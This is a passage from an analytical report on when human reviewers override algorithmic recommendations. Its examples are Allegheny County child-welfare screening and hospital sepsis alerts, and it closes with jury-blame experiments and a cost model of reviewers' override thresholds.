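The study tests whether people can make up for bad data. It defines an error as a gap between the displayed score and the one the model would have produced from correct records, though the model itself may also be wrong about a child. The study does not show that screeners recognized particular scores as suspicious. They may instead have given the score limited weight and relied on the records, which would have produced much the same pattern. They did not ignore the score, since their decisions moved closer to the model's assessments after launch. De-Arteaga and her coauthors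 think it helped that screeners had access to the underlying records, time to inspect them, and experience making the same decisions without a score.

The last of these conditions would disappear as people who had never worked without the tool replaced the older staff. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested whether this mattered. They divided 76 screeners into 11 seniors, who had worked at the hotline before the launch, 16 juniors, who had started afterward, and 49 temporary workers. For the 14,475 reports with both a displayed and an assessed score, they estimated the equation

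Y = β₀ + β₁S̃ + β₂G + θX + γ + ω + ε

where Y is 1 if staff screened the report in, S̃ is the displayed score, and G records whether that score was too low, correct or too high. X stands for the features of the report, such as the allegations and the children's ages, and γ and ω allow for differences between months and between supervisors.

When the analysis controlled only for the displayed score, an underestimate raised the chance of an investigation by 27 percentage points. When it controlled for all the variables in the equation, the increase fell to 12 points, so much of the correction probably came from recorded features of the case that any attentive screener would notice. An overestimate lowered the chance by less than four points. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that staff may care more about missing a child in danger than about an unnecessary investigation. Fear of blame would have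 the same effect, because a supervisor who screens out a high-scoring child is open to serious blame if that child is later hurt.

Juniors compensated for scores that were too low as well as seniors did, but they followed the displayed score slightly more closely. All else being equal, moving from the lowest score to the highest raised the chance of an investigation by about 15 percentage points for a senior and 21 for a junior. Cheng and Chouldechova did not have the data to judge which group made better decisions.

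The screeners' corrections helped individual children but did not expose the fault. In the early surveys, nearly three-quarters of screeners said they occasionally saw scores that seemed inaccurate, and another 11% said they often did. They told a supervisor, checked the data themselves or contacted the technical staff. The county fixed two other technical problems in November 2016, but this fault lasted until 2019.

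### Whether the overrides were good decisions

The Stanford evaluations compared outcomes for children before and after the county introduced the tool, but neither isolated the effect of overrides. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, covered about 31,000 children before the launch and 34,000 after it. They found that staff became better at choosing which children to investigate, with a larger share of those screened in needing further action or being reported again within 60 days. Part of this gain faded over time. Decisions to screen children out may have become slightly less accurate, mostly for children aged four to six, for whom the county had also dropped a routine home visit. Decisions did not become more consistent among the 11 screeners who handled many reports in both periods, but only a very large change would have been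 detectable in such a small group.

The 2023 evaluation found modest improvements. After staff screened a child out, the chance of another report within 180 days fell from 26.5% to 25.0%, and the chance of a report that led to services fell from 6.5% to 3.8%. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince warn that they could not separate the tool's effects from those of other policy changes, and that the COVID-19 pandemic began in the middle of the later period.

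Their figures do allow a rough check on the overrides. In the later period, staff screened out 928 high-risk children against the default. Judges removed 2.8% of them, or about 26 children, from home within 180 days, compared with 7.1% of screened-out children with equally high scores before the county had a tool. The default may have led supervisors to save their overrides for safer cases. But removals also fell among high-risk children whom staff did investigate, from 12.3% to 9.3%, so some of the drop must have other causes. About 36% of the 928 appeared in another report, almost the same share as before.

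Staff also overrode the low-risk default, screening in 339 children whom the software would have screened out. Investigators, who did not know the scores, took further action for 16% of these children and no further action for the other 84%. Without these overrides, the county might have missed around 54 children who needed help, though the true number is probably lower because some of the families already had an open case.

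Screening out a child in danger may leave that child without protection, and an unnecessary investigation brings a government caseworker into a family's home. The override rate alone can't show whether staff override the score too often, because the answer also depends on how one weighs these harms.

### Two findings about race

Researchers have concluded that workers reduced the racial disparities in the tool's scores, and also that the tool reduced disparities in workers' decisions. The first conclusion comes from Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), a group that includes some of the researchers who interviewed the screeners. In a GroupLens post about the research, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), they argue that workers made the results less unequal than the scores, intentionally or not. One worker dismissed a relative's prison sentence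 from ten years earlier as irrelevant to the family's present situation. The tool uses jail records, and the county acknowledges that criminal justice history may reflect institutional racial bias.

The second finding comes from a 2023 study by Katherine Rittenhouse, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan. The county's research review reports that they compared Black and white children before and after the launch, using reports that the tool did not affect to account for other trends. They estimated that the gap in investigation rates among the highest-risk reports shrank from 10.6 percentage points to 1.8, and the gap in removals after an investigation from 4.3 points to 1.2. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan had helped build the tool, so they had a stake in the results. But the Stanford evaluators also found that the gap in investigation rates among high-risk children had nearly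 disappeared. It closed because staff investigated more children of both races, with a larger increase for white children.

The studies can both be right because they make different comparisons. Cheng, Stapleton and their coauthors compare the decisions of workers who used the tool with decisions based on the tool alone, while Rittenhouse and her coauthors compare workers who used the tool with workers who did not have it. By the end of 2017, 47% of Black children had received a score between 15 and 20, compared with 39% of white children. A county that decided by score alone would therefore investigate Black children more often, even if it treated all children with the same score alike.

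The choice of measure can reverse the result. In the 2023 evaluation, after adjusting for children's scores and circumstances, the gap in investigation rates narrowed from 5.0 percentage points to 3.4. The county's review presents this as a 32% reduction, but the change was too small to rule out chance. Without adjustment, the gap widened from 6.7 points to 13.5. The adjusted figures will be more reassuring to people who regard the scores as a fair measure of danger than to those who think the scores partly reflect how closely public agencies watch Black families.

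The software fault also made staff's overrides look racially biased. During part of the period it affected, staff screened in Black children 3.5 percentage points more often than white children with the same displayed score, but the fault had inflated white children's scores more often. Once Cheng and Chouldechova accounted for this, the difference fell to 0.2 points.

Allegheny County decided against a randomized trial, the best design for measuring a tool's effect, mainly for practical reasons. According to the Allegheny review, a trial in Larimer County, Colorado, found that a similar tool halved the racial gap in investigations. This supports giving workers a score, but it doesn't show that they should override the score less often.

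### Plans for feedback on overrides

Allegheny County was still using the tool in April 2024, and supervisors regularly override the defaults, according to the county's review. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services planned to add a training module on how the tool works, change how it presents the scores, and give screeners individual feedback on overrides that improve or weaken performance. This feedback could teach screeners which disagreements with the tool are worth pursuing, or make them more cautious about disagreeing at all.

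To give useful feedback, the county also has to know which overrides were mistakes. This is easier when an override leads to an investigation, because a caseworker visits the family and reports what she finds. If a supervisor screens a report out, the county usually learns of a mistake only when somebody reports the child again or the child appears in other records, such as a hospital's.

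## Hospitals: nurses, doctors and clinical alerts

Many American hospitals use software that scans patients' records and alerts staff when a patient seems to be at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospital rules may then require a nurse to draw blood or give fluids unless a doctor agrees to an exception. Two nurses have publicly described pressure to follow such an alert against their own judgment. Most sepsis alerts are false, but a slow response to a real one can be fatal. Doctors have more authority to override an alert, but experiments with mock jurors suggest that they risk more blame if they override it and the patient is harmed.

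### How an alert becomes an order

About 1.7 million adult hospital stays a year in the US involve sepsis. Studies have linked each hour's delay in treatment with a 4% increase in mortality, according to Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. They tested a model from Epic Systems, which supplies hospitals with electronic health records. It is perhaps the most widely used machine learning model in health care. Every 15 minutes, it scores each patient from 0 to 100 based on information such as vital signs, laboratory results, medications and nurses' assessments.

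The hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert and decides who receives it. *Does AI-Driven Tool Improve Evidence-Based Care and Reduce Sepsis Mortality?* describes a similar system whose designers chose to notify emergency nurses rather than doctors.

The software only estimates a risk. The hospital's protocol is a fixed list of steps for staff to take in response, such as drawing blood or starting an infusion. If the protocol is mandatory, a nurse can follow it without asking anyone but needs a doctor's approval to depart from it. She has to involve a superior only if she disagrees, unlike Allegheny County's screeners, whose supervisors decide every report.

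An alert can also spare patients unnecessary treatment. According to the University of California, every emergency patient once went through a labor-intensive sepsis protocol, with repeated checks and fluids, although many did not need it. An AI model now helps staff rule out those who are not at serious risk.

### Melissa Beebe and Adam Hart

Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2023 about a sepsis alert for a patient with leukemia. She was sure the alert was wrong because the algorithm had not accounted for the leukemia. According to *Nurses vs. AI*, a Becker's Hospital Review summary of the story, she said she needed a doctor's approval to override the alert and could face discipline if she was wrong. She drew the patient's blood for testing, although this could expose him to infection and add to his costs. The test was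 negative for sepsis.

UC Davis replied that it recommends such protocols but does not require them. It said a nurse who strongly disagrees with an alert should use her clinical judgment and contact the physician. The hospital said it does not discipline nurses for an override "unless it is something that is blatantly against standards of care."

The two accounts conflict on whether the protocol was mandatory, but they are closer on discipline. Beebe feared punishment for a wrong override, and the hospital's exception covers some wrong overrides. A nurse can't be sure how a manager will later classify a missed case of sepsis. The hospital may never have punished anyone for a reasonable mistake, but a nurse who doesn't know that could still fear punishment.

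Adam Hart was working in the emergency department of St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, when a sepsis alert appeared for an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The charge nurse, who was directing the other nurses, told him to start intravenous fluids. Hart then saw that the woman had a dialysis catheter. Her kidneys were failing, and he warned that a lot of fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, but he refused. A doctor overheard them and stepped in.

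Two published versions of Hart's story differ on the treatment the patient received. In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026), the doctor ordered dopamine to raise the woman's blood pressure without adding fluid. In an earlier Associated Press report, carried in Euronews' *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025), she received a slow infusion of fluids after the doctor intervened. In both, Hart objected, the nurse in charge told him to follow the protocol, and a doctor changed the treatment. Both versions depend on Hart's account. The hospital told Scientific American that it could not comment on a specific case, and that AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgment.

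Beebe doubted that her patient had sepsis, while Hart objected to the treatment. Hart's patient may well have had sepsis, in which case the alert was correct but the fluids could still have harmed her. A more accurate model would not have solved that problem. The hospital needed to add an exception for kidney failure to the protocol or give nurses the authority to make one.

Neither published story describes anyone being disciplined. Beebe followed the alert, and a doctor took Hart's side. The only evidence for an override penalty at UC Davis is therefore Beebe's description of the rules, which her employer disputes. Beebe is also a representative of the California Nurses Association, a union that has campaigned over AI in hospitals.

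In another dispute at UC Davis, the hospital eventually agreed with much of Beebe's criticism. In 2023 it introduced the BioButton, a chest sensor that continuously tracks temperature, heart rate and breathing, in its bone marrow transplant unit. Beebe found the alerts vague, and often checked on them only to find no problem. She said nurses who raised questions came across to management as resistant to technology. After about a year, UC Davis decided not to adopt the device because its alerts had no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

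### How often the alerts are right

Researchers often measure a sepsis model by its AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In its own tests, Epic measured an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its first model. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers reported an AUC of 0.63 at their hospital. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. It flagged 18% of all hospitalized patients, and only 12% of those it flagged had sepsis.

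Part of the gap comes from the definition of sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had relied on billing codes. One of the Michigan researchers called these imprecise and not clinically meaningful, though he added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic objected that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to catch more possible cases. The company said a higher threshold would give attending doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

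The researchers had reported the same 183 patients as a sign of the model's weakness, because that was only 7% of the patients with sepsis. The model flagged about 7,000 hospital stays to find them, or 38 for each additional patient. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what staff must do after each alert. It may be reasonable to take a quick look at 38 patients to find one who needs antibiotics, but 38 full sepsis protocols would be much harder to justify.

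Later work raised a more basic doubt about whether the first model could detect sepsis before doctors suspected it. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders tests and drugs, and a model can learn to recognize those orders in the patient's record. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than a coin toss when it could use only data from before any test or treatment. An alert that follows a doctor's suspicion may therefore contain little independent information, even though it looks like a second opinion to a nurse.

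Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on about 227,000 patient visits at four health systems. To compare them fairly, they set each version's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases. The second version did better at every site. Dutta and her colleagues tested it at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, without showing the scores to staff.

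| Test | Version | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan, 2018–2019 | First | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Four health systems, 2023–2025 | First | 0.65–0.84 | 60% (fixed) | 7–14% |
| Four health systems, 2023–2025 | Second | 0.82–0.92 | 60% (fixed) | 13–26% |
| Mass General Brigham, 2024 | Second | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |

Most alerts are false even with the better model, because most patients don't have sepsis. In the second version's test at Michigan, about 41 in every 1,000 patients had it. The model flagged 25 of them, but it also flagged 17% of the other 959, or 163 people. So only 13% of the 188 flagged patients had sepsis.

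A nurse who dismissed every alert would therefore be right about most of these patients and would still do great harm. Let p be the chance that a flagged patient has sepsis, B the benefit of the protocol to a patient with sepsis and C its harm to a patient without it. Following an alert does more good than harm on average if

pB > (1 − p)C

At p = 0.13, the benefit B has to be at least 6.7 times the harm C. A blood test probably meets this condition, since it does little damage and early treatment can save a life. A large infusion of fluids for a dialysis patient probably does not, because C is high and B may be low or negative. A mandatory protocol applies the average values of p, B and C to everyone. Beebe had reasons to think that p was lower for her patient, and Hart could see that C was higher for his.

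False alarms also take time. Wong and colleagues calculate that staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis beginning within the next 12 hours. If a bedside check takes ten minutes, that is three and a half to six hours of work per case. Suppressing repeat alerts for the same patient would reduce the total but not make each alert more accurate. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, told Scientific American that roughly half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false, yet staff must evaluate each one and leave patients they already know to be at high risk. Kaiser said it rigorously tests its systems and that decisions remain with the care teams.

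The second version also can't produce a reliable score during the first hour of a visit without a blood count, and at Michigan 30% of patients with sepsis already met the criteria by then. Staff have to recognize these cases themselves, which will be harder for nurses who have learned to wait for an alert.

As of August 2025, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals used the second version, and more than 100 organizations still used the first. These results may not apply to Beebe's or Hart's alert, because the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* (2026) lists the developer of Hart's system as unknown, and the summary of Beebe's account does not name a developer.

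### The case for a prompt response

The best argument for sepsis protocols comes from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, credits TREWS with lower sepsis mortality, shorter organ failure and faster antibiotics. In a study at several hospitals, patients whose alerts received a prompt response did better. But the study was observational, and staff may have responded faster to patients whose sepsis was easier to recognize and treat, so the speed of the response may not explain the whole difference.

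A randomized trial in Thailand gives firmer evidence about the speed of treatment. With alerts from a machine learning model, 68% of emergency patients with sepsis got antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% under standard care, according to *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review. Only three of the 11 studies in the review examined what happened to patients or their treatment after hospitals began using such alerts, while the others developed or tested models.

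Clinicians responded to most TREWS alerts and were free to disagree with them. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports that the system produced 31,591 alerts over two years at five hospitals. Staff entered an evaluation for 89% of them and confirmed sepsis in 38% of the cases they evaluated, leaving about 17,000 that they declined to confirm. At one health system that used Epic's model, staff acknowledged only 13% of the alerts in 2023.

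The TREWS results support a rule that somebody must promptly examine every flagged patient, but not a rule that every flagged patient must receive the full protocol, because clinicians at these hospitals could say that a patient did not have sepsis. Hart did what the first rule requires. He examined the patient and found a reason to change the treatment.

Henry and her colleagues also interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at one of the hospitals, a 285-bed community hospital, between October 2018 and April 2019. The clinicians described TREWS as a second pair of eyes, and doctors said they relied on their own judgment when they disagreed with it. Clinicians could ask its designers questions and adjust the alerts' sensitivity. After early feedback from staff, the designers had set the system to alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction. This gave clinicians something they could check at the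 bedside, but it delayed the warning. Twenty interviews at one hospital can't show that staff elsewhere would respond as favorably, and several of the researchers had helped build the system.

### What the national quality measure rewards

American hospitals report how well they treat sepsis under a federal measure called SEP-1 (the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Management Bundle), a set of tests and treatments that staff must complete within fixed times. Before the hospital in the interview study adopted TREWS, its software used SEP-1's criteria for organ dysfunction to trigger a pop-up alert. One doctor found the alert irritating because it kept prompting him to reorder a blood test even after he had recorded that the patient did not have sepsis.

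SEP-1 scores hospitals on their care of patients who had sepsis. If a nurse overrides an alert and the patient does have sepsis, the delay can lower the hospital's score. If she puts a patient without sepsis through the protocol, the patient is exposed to discomfort and risk, but the case isn't counted. A hospital that wants a good score therefore has a reason to discourage overrides, even when most of them would be correct.

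At Mass General Brigham, 1.2% of patient visits met a version of the SEP-1 definition that a computer can check. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases and false alarms for that definition, 6.8% of flagged visits met it. A strict protocol would therefore cover about 14 patients who could not affect the hospital's score for each one who could.

Several clinicians interviewed by Henry and her colleagues worried that regulators would go further and use systems like TREWS to standardize care even when a clinician disagreed. They thought this could lead to overtreatment, especially if the alert came before any visible symptoms. Neither Beebe nor Hart blamed SEP-1 in the published accounts, so its influence on their hospitals' rules is an inference from the incentives. SEP-1 also has a sound purpose, since hospitals that are slow to give antibiotics endanger patients.

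### How many nurses can override

National Nurses United, the largest nurses' union in the US, surveyed 1,042 registered nurses about AI and reported the results by June 2023. Of the nurses surveyed, 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices about patient care or staffing that they believed were not in patients' best interest. The union then asked those nurses whether they could override the algorithm.

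| Answer | Share of the group | Approximate number of nurses | Share of all 1,042 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed to override | 17% | 43 | 4% |
| Needed permission from a doctor or supervisor | 34% | 85 | 8% |
| Not allowed to override | 31% | 78 | 7% |

The figures describe about 250 nurses who had already seen AI give what they considered bad advice, so they do not show that 31% of American nurses are forbidden to override an algorithm. The question also covered staffing decisions, which a bedside nurse might not control even without software. The union opposes much of the technology, and nurses who share its concerns may have been more likely to answer. Still, about two-thirds of the nurses who objected to a recommendation said they could not override it on their own, which makes Beebe's description of her hospital more plausible.

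The survey did not measure how often hospitals discipline nurses for overrides. By March 2025 the union had helped organize more than 20 demonstrations. One of its demands, which some legislators have since taken up, was protection from discipline for nurses who disregard automated advice. The demand is good evidence that nurses fear punishment, though it is weak evidence of how often hospitals punish them.

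Some nurses follow alerts even without the threat of punishment. Jeff Breslin, who trains nurses at a hospital in Lansing, Michigan, told the *Wall Street Journal* that newer nurses often trust the algorithm over their own observations. This sounds like automation bias. Other clinicians warned that penalties would make nurses rely on the software even more. A nurse who always follows the alert also gets less practice deciding when it is wrong.

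A team at Columbia University built an early warning model that draws on nurses' judgment. The model, called Concern, tracks how often and in what way nurses check on a patient, because nurses tend to watch a patient more closely when something seems wrong. In early results, it warned of deterioration five to 26 hours earlier than traditional methods did. Concern can use information that is never recorded as a diagnosis or a laboratory result, but only if nurses remain free to act on their suspicions.

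### Blame from a jury

A doctor doesn't need the kind of permission a nurse needs to override an algorithm, but she may have to defend the decision in court. Most malpractice cases settle privately, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge hypothetical ones.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) presented a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults with one of four scenarios. In each, an AI system recommended standard or nonstandard treatment, a doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and her decision harmed the patient. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* reports that a doctor who accepted advice to give standard care faced less liability than one who rejected it. When the AI recommended nonstandard care, a doctor who rejected the advice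 and gave standard care got no similar protection.

A simple model can explain both results. Suppose participants start with a level of blame L, reduce it by s if the doctor gave standard care, and reduce it by f if she followed the AI.

| AI's advice | Doctor's response | Treatment given | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accepts | Standard | L − s − f |
| Standard | Rejects | Nonstandard | L |
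| Nonstandard | Accepts | Nonstandard | L − f |
| Nonstandard | Rejects | Standard | L − s |

When the AI recommends standard care, a doctor who rejects its advice loses both reductions in blame. When it recommends nonstandard care, she gets only one of them, and if s and f are about equal, her choice makes little difference to the blame. On this reading, the override still carries a penalty of f, but the credit for standard care cancels it. Because an AI gave advice in all four scenarios, the experiment can't show whether following the advice lowers blame below the level a doctor would face without AI, or whether rejecting it raises blame above that level.

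In a study led by researchers at Brown University, more than 1,300 participants judged radiologists who had failed to find an abnormality. They saw the radiologist as more culpable if an AI system had detected it, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Lead author Michael Bernstein said that missing something AI had found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it with no AI. A hospital that buys an AI system could therefore increase its radiologists' legal risk for some mistakes they would have made anyway.

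The two experiments seem to conflict, since rejecting the AI's advice did not always put doctors at a disadvantage in the first. The type of decision may explain the difference. A doctor who rejects an unusual treatment can defend herself by pointing to standard care, but a radiologist who misses a brain bleed has no such defense, and the jurors know that the software found it. Neither experiment tested an alert like Beebe's, where a nurse objects and the hospital's protocol already defines the standard response.

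Information about the AI's mistakes can reduce the penalty. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants who saw the system's error rates judged radiologists less harshly. Dismissing a warning is more reasonable if most warnings are false. A doctor who had overridden a correct sepsis alert could point out that only 13 to 26% of flagged patients in the four-system study had sepsis, but a jury might think that was enough to justify a cheap test.

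How a hospital organizes the review also matters. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a 2026 experiment in which 282 people read about a patient who suffered irreversible brain damage after a radiologist missed a bleed that AI had flagged. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI flagged it. In the other, he also read it before seeing the AI's result. Nearly 75% of participants found that he had failed in his duty of care when he read the scan once, compared with 53% when he read it twice. If the groups were about equal in size, the margin of error on this 22-point difference is about 11 points either way.

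Forming an opinion before seeing the recommendation can also reduce automation bias, so two readings could protect the radiologist and the patient. But they take more of the radiologist's time, and even with two readings, more than half of the participants blamed him.

Grayson Baird, one of the study's authors, said these attitudes discourage radiologists from disagreeing with AI: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." Patients may undergo extra scans and tests because a doctor was unwilling to dismiss a false alarm. Baird's explanation is plausible, but the experiments did not test it, because they measured how people assign blame and not whether doctors change their decisions to avoid it.

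They also begin after the harm has occurred, which makes overriding look riskier than it may be. A doctor's overall legal risk is the chance that her decision harms the patient multiplied by the chance that a jury blames her for it. Suppose following a recommendation would harm 10% of patients like hers, and juries would blame her in half of those cases. Her overall risk would be 5%. If overriding it would harm only 4%, her risk would be 3% even if juries blamed her in three-quarters of those cases. In Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*, Alexander Stremitzer, one of the researchers behind the four-scenario experiment, similarly says doctors who strongly believe the AI is wrong should still not follow it, because they could prevent harm.

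In some countries, court-appointed experts determine liability instead of juries. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) designed a randomized trial to test whether the pattern seen with American juries extends to such systems.

Legal risk could also affect nurses who need a doctor's approval to override an alert. If a doctor agrees to skip the blood draw and the patient turns out to have sepsis, the record will show that she dismissed a correct alert. If she tells the nurse to follow the protocol and the test comes back negative, as it did for Beebe's patient, a lawsuit is very unlikely. No experiment has tested this situation, but a cautious doctor would have reason to refuse the nurse's request even if she thought the nurse was probably right.

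## What the cases share, and a model of the reviewer's choice

In all five settings, a wrong recommendation mainly harms someone other than the reviewer, while the reviewer bears at least part of the burden of an override. She can therefore have good reason to accept a recommendation she thinks is probably wrong.

| Setting | Pressure on the reviewer | Deviation that stays free | Who bears the harm | Strength of the evidence |
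|---|---|---|---|---|
| naviHealth | Target to keep stays within 1% of the prediction | Ending a stay early | Patients | Strong for the target (internal documents); moderate for discipline (former employees, whom the company disputes) |
| Cigna | Batches of denials to sign within seconds | None, because the only deviation is to pay, and the reason to pay is usually in a file the doctor hasn't opened | Patients and clinics | Fairly strong for the speed (internal documents, which Cigna disputes); none for an override penalty |
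| Content moderation | Quotas and accuracy scores | Whichever decision takes the fewest steps | Users | Moderate for quotas and scores (workers' accounts); weak for penalties aimed at overrides of the software |
| Allegheny County | Written justification for screening out a high-risk report | Investigating a low-risk family | Children and parents | Strong for the rule and the override rates (county data); moderate for felt pressure (interviews); none for discipline |
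| Hospitals | Doctor's approval for departing from a sepsis protocol | Raising concern about a patient with no alert | Patients | Weak (two nurses' accounts, one of which the hospital disputes) |

The pressure usually discourages overrides in only one direction. A naviHealth coordinator fell behind on her target when patients stayed longer than predicted, but not when they left early. An Allegheny supervisor has to write a justification to leave a high-scoring family alone, but not to investigate a low-scoring one.

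The evidence for rules and targets is stronger than the evidence for punishment. Public records don't show an employer in any of the five settings punishing someone solely for overriding an algorithm. But having to fill out a form or missing a target can be enough to change a reviewer's decision, and a simple model shows when this happens.

### When an override is worth it to the reviewer

Suppose a reviewer thinks that a recommendation is wrong with probability p. Three costs matter to her:

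- a is what she pays if she accepts a wrong recommendation, for example in guilt or complaints.
- k is what she pays if she overrides a right one, for example in blame.
- c is what she pays for any override, right or wrong, such as the time it takes to fill in a form.

These are costs to the reviewer, which may differ greatly from the harm to the patient or applicant. If she accepts the recommendation, her expected cost is pa. If she overrides it, her expected cost is (1 − p)k + c. She does better by overriding when pa > (1 − p)k + c, which rearranges to

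p > (c + k) / (a + k)

The right-hand side is her threshold, meaning how sure she has to be that the recommendation is wrong before an override is worth it to her.

| a | k | c | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.83 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.92 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.00 |

In the top row, both mistakes are equally bad for her and an override itself carries no penalty, so she follows her best guess. In the bottom row, c equals a, so even if she is certain the recommendation is wrong, accepting it leaves her no worse off than overriding it.

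The social worker in the invented benefits case is near the bottom of the table. Nobody would trace a fall back to her decision, so a is small. The form, the sign-off and the adherence target all add to c, because they burden her whether or not she is right.

Legal liability raises k instead, because it applies only if the override turns out badly. It can make her very cautious: with a = 1 and c = 0, raising k from 1 to 9 moves the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9. But raising k alone never brings the threshold to 1, so a reviewer who is certain will still override unless c is large enough to stop her.

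The third row of the table has no override penalty, yet the reviewer still needs to be 83% sure before overriding. An office would change little by abolishing its override form if it still blamed staff only for overrides that went wrong. Also lowering k to 0.2, so that both kinds of mistake were equally bad for her, would bring the threshold back to 0.5.

### A thousand cases

Suppose a reviewer handles 1,000 cases and her estimates of p are accurate.

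| Her estimate that the recommendation is wrong | Cases | Wrong recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 800 | 16 |
| 0.3 | 150 | 45 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 101 |

At a threshold of 0.5, she overrides the algorithm in the 50 cases in the third group. She catches 40 wrong recommendations and makes 10 mistaken overrides. Her catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations she corrects, is 40%. She lets through the other 61 wrong recommendations, so with the 10 mistaken overrides, 71 of the 1,000 decisions are wrong.

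At a threshold of 0.92, she overrides nothing, and all 101 wrong recommendations take effect. She has learned as much about each case as before and still thinks 50 of the recommendations are probably wrong.

The damage jumps rather than rising steadily with the penalty. With a = k = 1, she keeps overriding the third group until c reaches 0.6, where the threshold is 0.8, then stops altogether. In a real office p would take many values, so overrides would decline more gradually. Still, a brief form might end all overrides in an office where reviewers expect to answer for only one kind of mistake, even if it would do no harm where they expect to answer for both.

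Under an adherence target, whether an override is penalized depends on how many the reviewer has already made. A reviewer with 100 cases a month and a 95% target can make five overrides. In the example, an average of five cases in 100 belong to the third group, so the target allows enough overrides for an average month. But the number varies by chance, and about 38% of months would have six or more. In those months she would either miss the target or accept at least one recommendation she thinks has an 80% chance of being wrong.

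*Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) works out how someone should use a limited number of overrides. Its example is a caseworker who can move a homeless household from an emergency shelter, the default, to scarcer transitional housing. If she has one override left and two decisions to make, she should use it on the first only if the gain exceeds the gain she expects from keeping it for the second. She should save her overrides if a few cases offer much larger gains than the rest, and use them early if most gains are similar.

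The researchers compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis, using a baseline rule they reconstructed from past assignments. Caseworkers shifted their overrides toward whichever kind of housing had recent openings. Override rates were also highest on Mondays and early in the fiscal year, although staffing and intake schedules could explain that. A limit on overrides makes sense here because each one uses up a place that another household could have had. Many adherence targets limit overrides that don't use up anything so scarce, and a reviewer who wants to stay within such a target has to save overrides for cases she hasn't seen yet.

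### Why a quota works differently

The reviewer in the example knows which 50 cases are suspicious because she had time to look. Under a severe productivity quota, she can't tell the cases apart, so she has to treat each one as average, with p of about 0.1. At any threshold above that, she accepts everything and lets through all 101 wrong recommendations. Removing the override penalty wouldn't help, because the threshold would then be 0.5, which is still far above 0.1. If she overrode everything instead, she would make 899 mistakes.

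Most quotas leave some time for review. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states the limit as an inequality in which the number of cases multiplied by the time a proper review takes can't exceed the reviewers' total time. If a proper review takes ten minutes, 1,000 cases need about 167 hours. A quota of four minutes per case allows about 67 hours, enough to review 400 cases properly. If the reviewer chooses those 400 at random and accepts the rest, she will catch about 16 wrong recommendations instead of 40.

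*Flow-by-Flow* cites research on patent examiners whose promotions reduced the hours they had for each application. After a promotion, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. No algorithm was involved, so this is evidence only about time pressure.

An override penalty can also discourage a reviewer from looking in the first place. Suppose a check costs her effort e and reveals for certain whether the recommendation is wrong. If she accepts without checking, her expected cost is pa. If she checks, she pays e, plus c whenever she finds a mistake and overrides it. Checking is worthwhile to her only if

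p(a − c) > e

With p = 0.1, a = 1 and no override penalty, she will check if the effort required is less than 0.1. With a penalty of c = 0.5, the effort has to be less than 0.05. A doctor who knows that she won't contest a denial has no reason to open the file. Her employer may then think she checks the files and never finds anything wrong, although she has stopped checking them.

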